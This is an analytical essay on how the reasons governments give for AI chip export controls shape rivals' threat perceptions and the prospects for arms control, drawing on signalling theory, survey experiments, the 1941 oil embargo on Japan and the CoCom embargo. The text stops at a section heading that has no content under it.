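# How the stated reasons for AI chip restrictions affect rivals' threat perceptions and the prospects for arms control

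## AI chip restrictions and the reasons governments give for them

AI chip restrictions are government rules that limit foreign sales of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They are export controls, which means they either forbid a sale abroad or require a government licence for it. The United States has the most extensive set, which it directs mainly at China and has extended in steps since October 2022.

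Governments usually publish a reason along with a restriction, in the text of the rule, a speech or a press statement. American officials have at various times justified the chip controls as a way to keep computing power from the Chinese armed forces, to preserve an American lead, and to close loopholes that smugglers use. Since 2025 they have also treated permission to buy as something with a price. The stated reason can matter only through what Beijing concludes from it. A Chinese government that thinks Washington wants only to slow its weapons programmes has less cause for alarm than one that suspects containment, an effort to hold back China's economy and technology as a whole. A government that suspects containment has reason to retaliate, to build its own chip industry at almost any expense, and to doubt that accepting limits on weapons or AI would win it any relief. However, officials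 can announce whatever reason they like with little consequence for themselves.

### Why chips limit AI training

A chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and contains billions of components that store, move and process data. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says more advanced chips are used in AI, communications products, medical devices and weapons. The legal term for goods with both civilian and military uses is "dual-use".

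Training an AI model means running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. The largest models need the processing power, or compute, of thousands of top-end chips working together. Training speed also depends on how quickly data moves. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that chips in a cluster must constantly exchange results, and that each processor sits idle unless memory supplies data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks storage in layers close to the processor, delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes for traditional memory. Developers who cannot get the best chips can link a larger number of weaker ones, which CSIS considers very inefficient but workable. Restrictions therefore make training slower and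 more expensive, but a determined government can pay the extra cost.

Few companies can make AI chips or the memory, software and equipment they require. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix of South Korea held 53 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and the American firm Micron 9 percent. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, lead in chip-design software along with Siemens EDA, and much of the manufacturing equipment comes from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and a few American suppliers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this concentration in the United States and a small number of allies makes it possible to use export controls as "nonproliferation tools". The option may not last. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have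 Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, note that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, already makes fairly advanced chips without ASML's best machines, though its most ambitious chips reportedly have low yields and high costs.

### How an export control works

The American export control system grew out of wartime powers, and its official purpose soon changed while the controls themselves stayed much the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), Congress extended the President's control over exports after 1945 because lawmakers feared that heavy demand for American goods from war-damaged Europe and East Asia would cause inflation. By 1949 the concern was the Soviet Union. That year's Export Control Act gave its purposes as protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and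 guarding national security, and Western governments began to coordinate their embargoes through a committee called CoCom. The present statute dates from 2018 and has no expiry date. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods, and it can issue rules without first inviting public comment.

BIS starts from a list of controlled goods defined by technical thresholds. The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Companies have an incentive to design chips that fall just below the thresholds. When the 2022 rule limited the speed of the links between chips, Nvidia made versions of its best chips with slower links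 for China, and BIS replaced that test with others a year later.

Whether a chip on the list can be sold depends on the licence policy. BIS expects to refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", while officials weigh each application under case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the H200 and weaker chips on the list but moved them from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Among other conditions, shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. BIS expected the change to lead to about 100 more applications a year.

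Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations whose activities US officials consider contrary to national security or foreign policy, and a separate list covers military end users. A business can escape these controls if a listed company sells it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, which the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei sold to a government consortium in November 2020, after BIS had listed Huawei. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed its partnerships with American firms. BIS later wrote a rule extending the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but paused it in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

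A country-wide rule avoids the problem of identifying buyers by requiring a licence for all of them. It can also cover the country's companies abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when the firm is located elsewhere.

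The foreign direct product rule goes further. It lets Washington claim authority over goods that no American company made, if the foreign factory that made them uses American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to any manufacturer making chips for Huawei, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) expanded it.

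In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on rented computing, which lets a Chinese company use chips in, say, Malaysia over the internet without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute, about 760 H200s' worth, to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

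### Five reasons and what each would imply

If officials mean what they say, their stated reason for restricting chips implies how far the rules should reach and what they should be prepared to offer the rival. The last two columns below list these implications, inferred from the logic of each reason.

| Stated reason | Scope to expect if sincere | Offers to the rival to expect if sincere |
|---|---|---|
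| Military end use: keep the goods from the rival's armed forces | Military buyers and their suppliers; civilian customers can still buy | Licences in return for inspections and proof of civilian use |
| Technological lead: stay ahead of the rival | The whole country, manufacturing equipment included, with thresholds that move as the technology improves | Older generations of chips, and nothing that would close the gap |
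| Bargaining: trade access for money or concessions | Whatever the rival most wants, in a form officials can quickly reverse | An explicit price, and relief once the rival pays |
| Stopping evasion: make existing rules work | Third countries, subsidiaries and rented computing, but no new kinds of goods | Exemptions for buyers who accept checks; cooperation against smuggling |
| Non-proliferation: keep dangerous AI from reckless or malicious users | All destinations, friends included, and model weights as well as chips | Access for anyone who meets a security standard, and limits that the restricting government also accepts |

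The breadth of chip restrictions is a poor test of whether the military reason for them is sincere. China's policy of military–civil fusion seeks military uses for commercial technology, and a Congressional Research Service brief, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, reports some experts' view that the policy blurs the line between civilian and military users on which end-user rules depend. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China. An official concerned only with weapons might therefore restrict every buyer, having no good way to tell them apart. American practice used to be far looser. Before May 2020 BIS waived licences for many controlled goods bound for civilian use in China, and over that year it required them for only 2.1 percent of some $22.6 billion in dual-use exports. A better test is whether a government offers access to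 chips in exchange for inspections, because one that worries about end use ought to want inspections enough to make that trade.

The non-proliferation reason has a similar difficulty. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models as well as chips. Its stated goal, in the words of the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, was to keep such models from "malicious actors" while giving secure foreign buyers access. The controls' worldwide reach fits that goal, but the framework presumed denial for China, Russia and North Korea, while data centres in most countries could earn approval. Beijing could fairly read this as a rule about China itself rather than about how well it guarded its computers. The Trump administration stopped enforcing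 the framework in May 2025 and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

Governments often give several reasons for one decision. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" in the text of the rule. In a BIS press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, talked about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and elsewhere said "the United States is getting 25% of the chips". That last reason, which refers to a 25 percent tariff on each shipment, is almost purely about bargaining.

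The November 2026 rule on rented computing is harder to classify. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule itself contains a broader sentence, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), about undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips. That would cover a commercial chatbot as well as a weapons laboratory. Yet the licence requirement exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because the Commerce Department judged that these do not pose the same threat. A policy of pure containment would have had no reason to exempt them.

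### Escalation, hedging and willingness to negotiate

Three kinds of response recur in the cases, and each needs an indicator that an outsider can observe.

Escalation here means retaliating with a new restriction or penalty that hurts the other side's companies or supplies. China has put its own export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets. It opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, and its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened an anti-dumping investigation of American analog chips in September 2025. An angry press statement does not count. China's World Trade Organization complaint against the chip controls does not quite count either, because it takes the dispute to a legal process, although *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) lists it alongside the mineral export controls.

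Hedging means preparing for the worst reading of the other side's intentions while continuing to deal with it. Its signs are public money for domestic chips, instructions to buy local products, and stockpiling. Dutch sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips, doubled between 2022 and 2023 and doubled again the following year. This looks like stockpiling, though a growing industry would also buy more machines. Such signs are hard to attribute to the controls because China was taking similar steps before them. Beijing adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014 with the aim of world leadership by 2030, and in 2020, two years before the main chip controls, its antitrust regulator required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Liu and Lee argue that controls often boost Chinese self-reliance unintentionally. They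 may be right, but only spending above the earlier trend, or a change in the direction of spending, is evidence for this.

The talks that governments open, suspend or conclude on weapons or AI show how willing they are to negotiate on those subjects. Bargaining over export controls is a separate matter, because a government can make a trade deal while refusing to discuss missiles. In a July 2025 trade deal, Washington lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

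### What the evidence can support

Governments also use their public reactions to chip policy to influence rivals. After Washington approved sales of the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, in August 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it. They may have feared hidden tracking features, wanted to protect Huawei's competing chips, or, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, wanted to press for something better than the H20. Their public statement would be the same in each case. When an American official signalled tighter controls in late November 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-linked newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese analysts who thought that a shift to domestic chips could speed up. Beijing would want Washington to hear that whether or not it was true. The same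 analysts conceded that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to computing power, which is more informative because it weakens the message Beijing would want to send.

American intentions are not much easier to establish. The Commerce Department issued the November 2026 rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports remarks in which Trump described a split among his officials, one of whom wanted "to be friendly with China" and another "to have a blowup". The administration may not have had a single motive for Beijing to detect.

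Overlapping events make it hard to tell what a government is responding to. BIS released that rule days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving a business partner under scrutiny for possible chip diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November, the date set for Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. A Chinese response that week could have concerned the rule, its timing, the summit or Taiwan. Tariffs create the same problem for most of 2025, as do missile deployments in the 1980s.

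The most useful comparisons still available involve roughly similar goods but different stated reasons. The United States has both blocked and allowed sales of Nvidia chips to China within a couple of years, with very different explanations. The Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking equipment much as the United States does, but their rules name no country. For the Cold War, historians can sometimes compare what leaders said in private with what they told the public. Purchasing decisions are also useful evidence. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 while their government reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, a disagreement that would not appear in official statements.

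The comparisons can also count against the idea that reasons matter. If MOFCOM responds with the same measures and at the same speed to a control justified on narrow military grounds and to one justified on openly commercial grounds, the wording probably has very little effect. With so few cases, it is easier to reach that negative finding than to estimate confidently how much difference a better-chosen reason would have made.

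## When a rival has grounds to believe a stated reason

Officials can announce any reason they like, so a rival has grounds to believe the stated reason for a chip control only if a government with other aims would probably not have given that reason, or would not have acted consistently with it. Political scientists developed this idea over several decades, mostly with troops and missiles in mind. It also applies to chips but needs some adjustment, mainly because a chip has no military or civilian purpose until somebody installs it.

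### Signals, indices and spirals

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a diplomatic note, and honest and deceitful governments can send the same one equally easily. An index is a statement or action that observers think reflects the sender's real capabilities or intentions, which would make it hard to fake. A press statement that a rule concerns only military users is a signal. The record of which buyers officials refuse is closer to an index, since a government that wanted to hold back civilian industry would defeat its own purpose by letting civilian firms buy. Jervis also warned that a sender who learns which indices a rival is watching can manipulate them. Washington, for example,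 could approve a few conspicuous civilian sales and refuse the more important ones.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two models of how conflicts get worse. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and takes mildness for weakness, so firmness is the right policy. In the spiral model, a frightened rival sees a firm measure as a threat and arms or retaliates. The first government then treats that reaction as proof of aggression and becomes firmer still. Jervis thought that each model fits some conflicts, so policymakers have to judge the rival's aims before choosing between them. Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) likewise distinguishes "greedy" from insecure states. He notes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state includes economic policies to weaken it, whereas an insecure state presents the security dilemma, in which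 one side's protective steps make the other feel less safe.

Leaders in a spiral also tend to assume that the rival knows their intentions are limited, because they know it themselves. An American official who sincerely believes that chip controls concern only the Chinese armed forces may therefore see China's restrictions on rare-earth exports as unprovoked. Officials in the government that gave the stated reason have trouble seeing the simpler explanation, which is that Beijing never believed it.

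### What makes a statement costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their interests credible. They can sink costs by doing something costly up front, such as mobilising troops, whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they back out, usually punishment by voters. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

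Fearon wrote about how states show resolve, but Washington's main difficulty is showing why it wants the controls. The sales that American chip companies lose are a sunk cost and good evidence that the US government cares about the controls. They are no evidence of why, because a government worried about missiles and a government worried about Chinese growth would both accept the loss. A speech promising to limit the controls would also do little to bind a president, since American voters are unlikely to punish one for being tougher on China than promised. A statute barring the Commerce Department from restricting chips for verified civilian use would tie the government's hands much more tightly.

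Andrew Kydd's "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation" (2000) applies costly signalling to reassurance. In its model, neither of two states knows whether the other would rather cooperate or exploit it. A trustworthy state can make a concession that is too risky for an exploitative state to copy but small enough that the trustworthy state can survive getting nothing in return. If such a concession exists, making it distinguishes the two types. Kydd uses this to explain why Mikhail Gorbachev's military concessions persuaded Western leaders at the end of the Cold War. For AI chips, the equivalent would be selling large numbers of good ones to inspected Chinese civilian firms, which would badly set back a government set on containment.

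Statements that carry no such burden can still be informative in some circumstances. Trager points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a government that threatens another changes how the other sees it. The threatened state may arm, look for allies or reduce its dependence, so only a fairly resolved government will make the threat. The prospect of these reactions also leads some resolved governments to keep quiet, and war can follow because the other side had no warning. An American administration that wanted to contain China would have a similar motive to deny it, because an admission would encourage Beijing to spend even more on its own chip industry.

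### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difference between denials and admissions easier to see. Suppose Beijing thinks that Washington is either a limited sender, which wants only to keep chips from an army, or a containing sender. The rule is:

odds of containment after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence from a containing sender ÷ probability of it from a limited sender)

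The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Beijing starts at even odds that Washington seeks to contain China, and Washington then denies it. If a government with limited aims would issue that denial with probability 0.9 and one seeking containment with probability 0.8, the odds of containment fall from 1 to 0.89, and Beijing's belief in it from 50 to 47 percent. Washington next issues a broad rule covering all of China. If a government with limited aims would do that with probability 0.3 and one seeking containment with probability 0.9, the odds triple and the belief rises to 73 percent.

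Now replace the denial with an open statement that the sender wants the biggest lead it can get, of the kind that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made in September 2022 when he spoke of "as large of a lead as possible". Suppose a limited sender would say this with probability 0.1 and a containing sender with probability 0.6. The belief jumps to 86 percent, and to 95 percent after the broad rule. (A containing government may both deny and admit its aim, through different officials, which is why its two probabilities add up to more than one. Each calculation uses only one of the statements.)

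| Belief in containment at the start | After a denial | After a denial and a broad rule | After an admission | After an admission and a broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 40% | 60% | 82% |
| 50% | 47% | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

Both kinds of government would issue the denial, so it has little effect. A government with limited aims would rarely make the admission, so on these numbers it would take sixteen independent denials to cancel it, and denials from officials who share talking points are not independent. A government that wants Beijing to believe its aims are limited therefore gains more by avoiding careless boasts than by repeating its reassurances.

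The effect is smaller if a government with limited aims would often talk this way too. Politicians boast to voters, and officials oversell policies to Congress. If a government with limited aims would make the same statement with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the rival's belief that its aims are not limited rises only to 67 percent. Chinese analysts could easily overestimate or underestimate how much American talk is meant for Americans.

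### Why dual-use goods make this harder

The broad rule in the example is strong evidence of containment only because a sender with limited aims seemed unlikely to issue one. That assumption is doubtful for dual-use goods. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's "Dual Use Deception" (2023) classifies technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how far they are integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors need deeper access to detect cheating. When the technology is also highly integrated, that access reveals more about the country's other uses of it. Arms control is hardest when both problems occur, because inspections light enough for the inspected state to accept would miss violations.

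AI chips seem to make negotiation harder and suspicion more likely, because the same data centre can train both a shopping assistant and a targeting system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the political economy of the buyer's country matters as well as the hardware. Kot considers how closely the civilian and military industrial bases are interwoven and how far private firms answer to the state, since a subordinate firm is less able to refuse when officials want its technology for military use. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve dual-use exports for civilian users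 and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. According to Kot, officials found that distinction harder to maintain as more Chinese companies appeared to have military links and as Xi Jinping's policies bound parts of Chinese society more closely to national security. He argues that this helped move Washington from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country.

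He advises caution about the argument, which rests on one country. He also allows that the link between poor distinguishability and tighter controls may be spurious, since American officials who already fear China may see its companies as arms of the state because of that fear. Even if he is only partly right, the calculation changes. Raising the probability that a limited sender issues a country-wide rule from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the belief in containment after a denial and a broad rule from 73 percent to 53 percent.

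Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on how many Chinese chip buyers do military work. Beijing has better information about which firms do, and it may consider the civilian ones plainly innocent. The broad rule then looks excessive to Beijing, and a sincere explanation sounds like a pretext. A government that did want containment could also justify the rule by saying that military and civilian users are hard to tell apart.

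### Assurances, and what compliance would earn

Even a rival that believes the stated reason may see no point in complying. The economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" influences someone only if it comes with an implied promise not to shoot if they stop. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) develop this into a theory in which a state's power makes its threats easier to believe but its assurances more doubtful, because it can easily make more demands. They think a powerful state can compensate with a reputation for restraint, earned by keeping its agreements and making no further demands of those who comply.

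Previous conduct can damage that reputation as well. When Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology, Gorbachev pointed to ordinary goods that Washington would not sell him. The chip controls have a similar history. In 2022 BIS set limits that Nvidia then designed chips to meet, and BIS later replaced them. American officials saw this as closing a loophole, but a Chinese official could just as reasonably conclude that meeting an American limit leads Washington to tighten it.

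*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threat more believable make its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method of counting. He also found that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as promises of restraint. He defines coercion as requiring a threatened punishment, a demand, and at least an implied assurance that compliance will prevent the punishment. Many chip restrictions don't meet this definition, because a rule meant to preserve a technological lead contains no demand and nothing Beijing could do would lift it. Such a rule may still slow Chinese AI, but it gives American negotiators nothing to trade unless the United States attaches a condition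 for lifting it.

Where there is a condition, Pauly identifies several reasons why the target may expect punishment anyway, with a remedy for each. They transfer to chips fairly directly:

- The sender may have several demands tied to the same punishment. Pauly argues that South Africa had little reason to give up its nuclear weapons programme under sanctions because the sanctions also concerned apartheid. A Chinese government that accepted limits on military AI could similarly expect the chip controls to continue because of Taiwan or trade. The remedy is to attach each demand to its own penalty, as the Obama administration did in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal when it kept missiles and regional policy out of the negotiation.
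- Someone else may impose the punishment. A president who relaxes a control may face a Congress that wants to restore it. Here the remedy is for the sender to show that it can control potential spoilers.
- Compliance may reveal something that invites new threats. Chinese companies that opened their data centres to inspectors could expose military customers, or undeclared chips, and so give Washington grounds for stricter rules. Pauly's remedy is for the sender to disclose privately what it already knows, so that the target has less to lose by admitting it.

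Iraq is his clearest case of assurance failing. After the Gulf War, Iraq at first gave way to American pressure, destroyed its weapons programme and admitted inspectors. During the 1990s, however, its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that their only choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. Libya is a more awkward case, because American and British officials took great care to reassure Muammar Gaddafi before he gave up his weapons programmes in 2003, but eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him. Anyone advising a government against trusting American assurances can cite that episode.

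However, Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, conclude from a formal model that threats are useful in a wide range of disputes, while assurances are needed only where war would follow without them. Beijing may put up with chip controls for years without much reassurance if retaliating would hurt it more.

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why the prospect of later disputes can outweigh the terms of the present one. A target that expects many more conflicts with the sender fears that conceding now will weaken its position in all of them, by costing it resources and giving it a reputation for yielding. Allies expect fewer conflicts, so they concede more readily. The paradox is that governments are quickest to sanction adversaries, from whom they gain the least. On this account, giving containment as the reason for sanctions makes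 concessions even less likely, because it tells the target to expect a long conflict. AI could raise the stakes further. Rendall and his co-authors describe a belief that the first country to develop AI far beyond human ability could dominate the rest, and any leader who held it would find concessions on chips very hard to accept. Rendall and his co-authors judge, though, that China does not yet appear bent on such a race.

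### The oil embargo on Japan, 1941

The standard example of a trade restriction that ended in war is the American freeze of Japanese assets in 1941. The United States supplied roughly four-fifths of Japan's oil. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japanese buyers needed a licence to pay for anything. The White House said it wanted to prevent Japan from using American finance and trade in ways that harmed national defence. Many historians think Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, which fits a remark that Pauly quotes about slipping a noose around Japan's neck to "give it a jerk now and then". Officials in Washington then declined to release the money, Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed their own restrictions, and the freeze became an almost complete embargo.

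The political scientist Dale Copeland explains the result through his theory of trade expectations, set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Dependence on foreign goods favours peace as long as leaders expect to go on buying them. When they expect the supply to end, the same dependence becomes a reason to fight before their country weakens. At the end of July the Japanese naval chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that oil stocks would last about two years, or eighteen months in a war. Japanese leaders could therefore calculate what they would lose by waiting. They sought self-reliance by seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

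Talks continued into the autumn, but in late November Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked Japan to leave China as well as Indochina. Japan's move into Indochina had prompted the oil cutoff, but leaving it was now one of several conditions for getting oil again. Japanese leaders treated Hull's demands as an ultimatum and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had plans to expand southward, so the embargo did not create its ambitions. It probably affected the timing, and it made the moderates' case in Tokyo much harder. The official explanation for the freeze seems to have mattered far less than the loss of the oil. The parallel with chips is loose, because installed chips work for years and China can make weaker ones at home. Beijing faces a disadvantage that may grow, but no date on which its computers will stop.

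### What experiments show about reading motives

Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, so researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant, which historical cases rarely allow. In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. It promised peaceful relations and threatened to press American forces if refused. The researchers varied which country was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over disputed islands or had later demanded more.

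A record of restraint raised confidence in the Chinese assurance by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Chinese military superiority lowered that confidence by about a fifth of a point but raised belief in the threat by 0.4 points. Restraint did not weaken the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. These effects were modest, and each factor alone explained less than 2 percent of the variation in trust in the assurance. Still, the Chinese leader's friendly words were the same in every version of the story, so the gain in confidence from restraint came from what China had done.

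*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024), the study closest to the spiral model, reports parallel experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Judgements in both countries were consistent with the security dilemma, more strongly so among Chinese respondents. The study also tested a popular remedy, prompting people to consider the other side's point of view. This changed respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. Someone who tries to imagine a rival's thinking may conclude that the rival is frightened or that it is about to act, and prior beliefs probably influence which conclusion they reach. Abbe (2026), writing for the US Army War College, also warns of risks in using perspective-taking to cure misperception. Washington could therefore fully explain its military worries to a Chinese audience and leave that audience more alarmed.

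Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel surveys in China and the United States in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about things theorists expect to reduce fear: whether offensive and defensive capabilities can be told apart, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily lowered perceived threat. The result for distinguishability is a reason not to expect better labelling of civilian chips to calm either public by itself. Strength may not calm people either. Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, assigned respondents in the same two countries to lead an imaginary strong or weak country, and those leading the strong one saw a neighbour's weapons programme as more threatening. In China, the sense of power also increased the effect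 of existing beliefs that the neighbour was aggressive.

None of these experiments varied the reason a government gave for an export control, which would be the direct test, and none questioned the people who decide policy in Beijing. Cebul and his co-authors argue that leaders should care about assurances at least as much as ordinary citizens do, because leaders think further ahead. There is some support for generalising from the public to leaders. Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis of 162 paired experimental treatments found that political scientists overstate the gap between elites and the public. Kertzer, Yarhi-Milo and Renshon also tested costly signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands changed the members' assessments of resolve, though how credible they found the signals varied with their general outlook on foreign policy.

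But leaders also have intelligence reports, advisers and careers at stake, and no survey reproduces these. Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) found that small groups initially judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. If Beijing's leaders behave like those groups, reassuring them after they have settled on containment as the explanation will have even less effect than the arithmetic above suggests. Another study by Kertzer and colleagues found that more contextual detail dampens experimental effects. Real chip controls come with a great deal of detail, so changing the explanation may have a smaller effect in practice than in the laboratory.

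### Whether words matter at all

Many scholars of international politics would consider most of this irrelevant. John Mearsheimer, the best-known advocate of offensive realism, argues that governments can never be sure of one another's intentions, which may change anyway, and so must respond to capabilities. On this view, Beijing responds to how much compute it loses. A control on the most advanced chips hampers Chinese AI by the same amount whatever reason officials give for it, and a prudent Chinese government would build its own supply either way. The small effect of the denial in the worked example is consistent with this view, and so is the timing of Beijing's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency, which began well before the main controls.

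The argument is strong for denials and weaker for admissions. It also treats each government as a single rational actor. Public statements can change a country's domestic politics even when its leaders learn nothing new from them and no one is persuaded of American sincerity. An experiment conducted during the US–China trade war, described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found that some ways of presenting a de-escalation as a win reduced the public support the Chinese government lost by de-escalating. When Americans used the same language about themselves, they could undermine Beijing's effort to de-escalate, even if the United States had backed down. An American official who relaxes a chip control and then boasts about the bargain could thus make it harder for Chinese leaders to offer anything in return. An open admission of containment could likewise help officials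 in Beijing who want to spend on domestic chips prevail over companies that would rather buy from Nvidia.

Governments also address their stated reasons to countries other than the rival. International trade law permits restrictions that a government considers necessary for its essential security, but does not protect restrictions meant only to preserve a commercial lead. A military reason is therefore useful in a legal dispute whether or not the rival believes it, which gives the rival another reason to doubt it. Allied governments also need a reason to give their own exporters. A Dutch or Japanese minister can defend lost sales more easily as a contribution to keeping weapons from an adversary than as help for American companies. If allies join a restriction only because they accept the narrow reason, there is a limit to how far Washington can widen it without losing them. Beijing can observe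 that limit, which is better evidence of restraint than any official statement.

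## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1975

Allied governments held Washington back in this way for much of the Cold War, mainly in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), where Western states agreed what they would not sell to communist countries. While the embargo was in force, Congress changed the legal reason for it twice, and Moscow signed its first nuclear arms agreements with Washington. The embargo is therefore one of the better historical tests of whether the stated reason matters, although wars and changes of leadership coincided with many of the steps.

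### How CoCom decided what to forbid

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members, and by 1953 it included Japan and most of NATO. No treaty created it, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a former research office of the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever put their understanding in writing. Meetings were confidential, and publicity might have forced some European members to withdraw. European voters therefore heard little about the embargo, and most of the public justification for it came from Washington.

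Delegates kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military uses. They rarely argued about weapons or reactors. The industrial list, which included computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment, was divided into Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell List I goods without the committee's permission. They could sell List II goods up to a fixed quantity, and List III goods as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

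Every decision had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale. But delegates met weekly to consider requests for one-off exceptions and granted nearly all of them, so the embargo was much looser in practice than its lists suggest. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of those cases. American exporters nonetheless received about half of the exceptions granted in the 1970s, largely because they led the world in computers.

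Washington had enormous economic leverage over the other members at first. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the bloc, though no president ever carried out the threat. American economic and military aid to Western Europe fell from about $6.3 billion in 1949 to $2.0 billion in 1955. By then, Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

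### Economic warfare or strategic embargo

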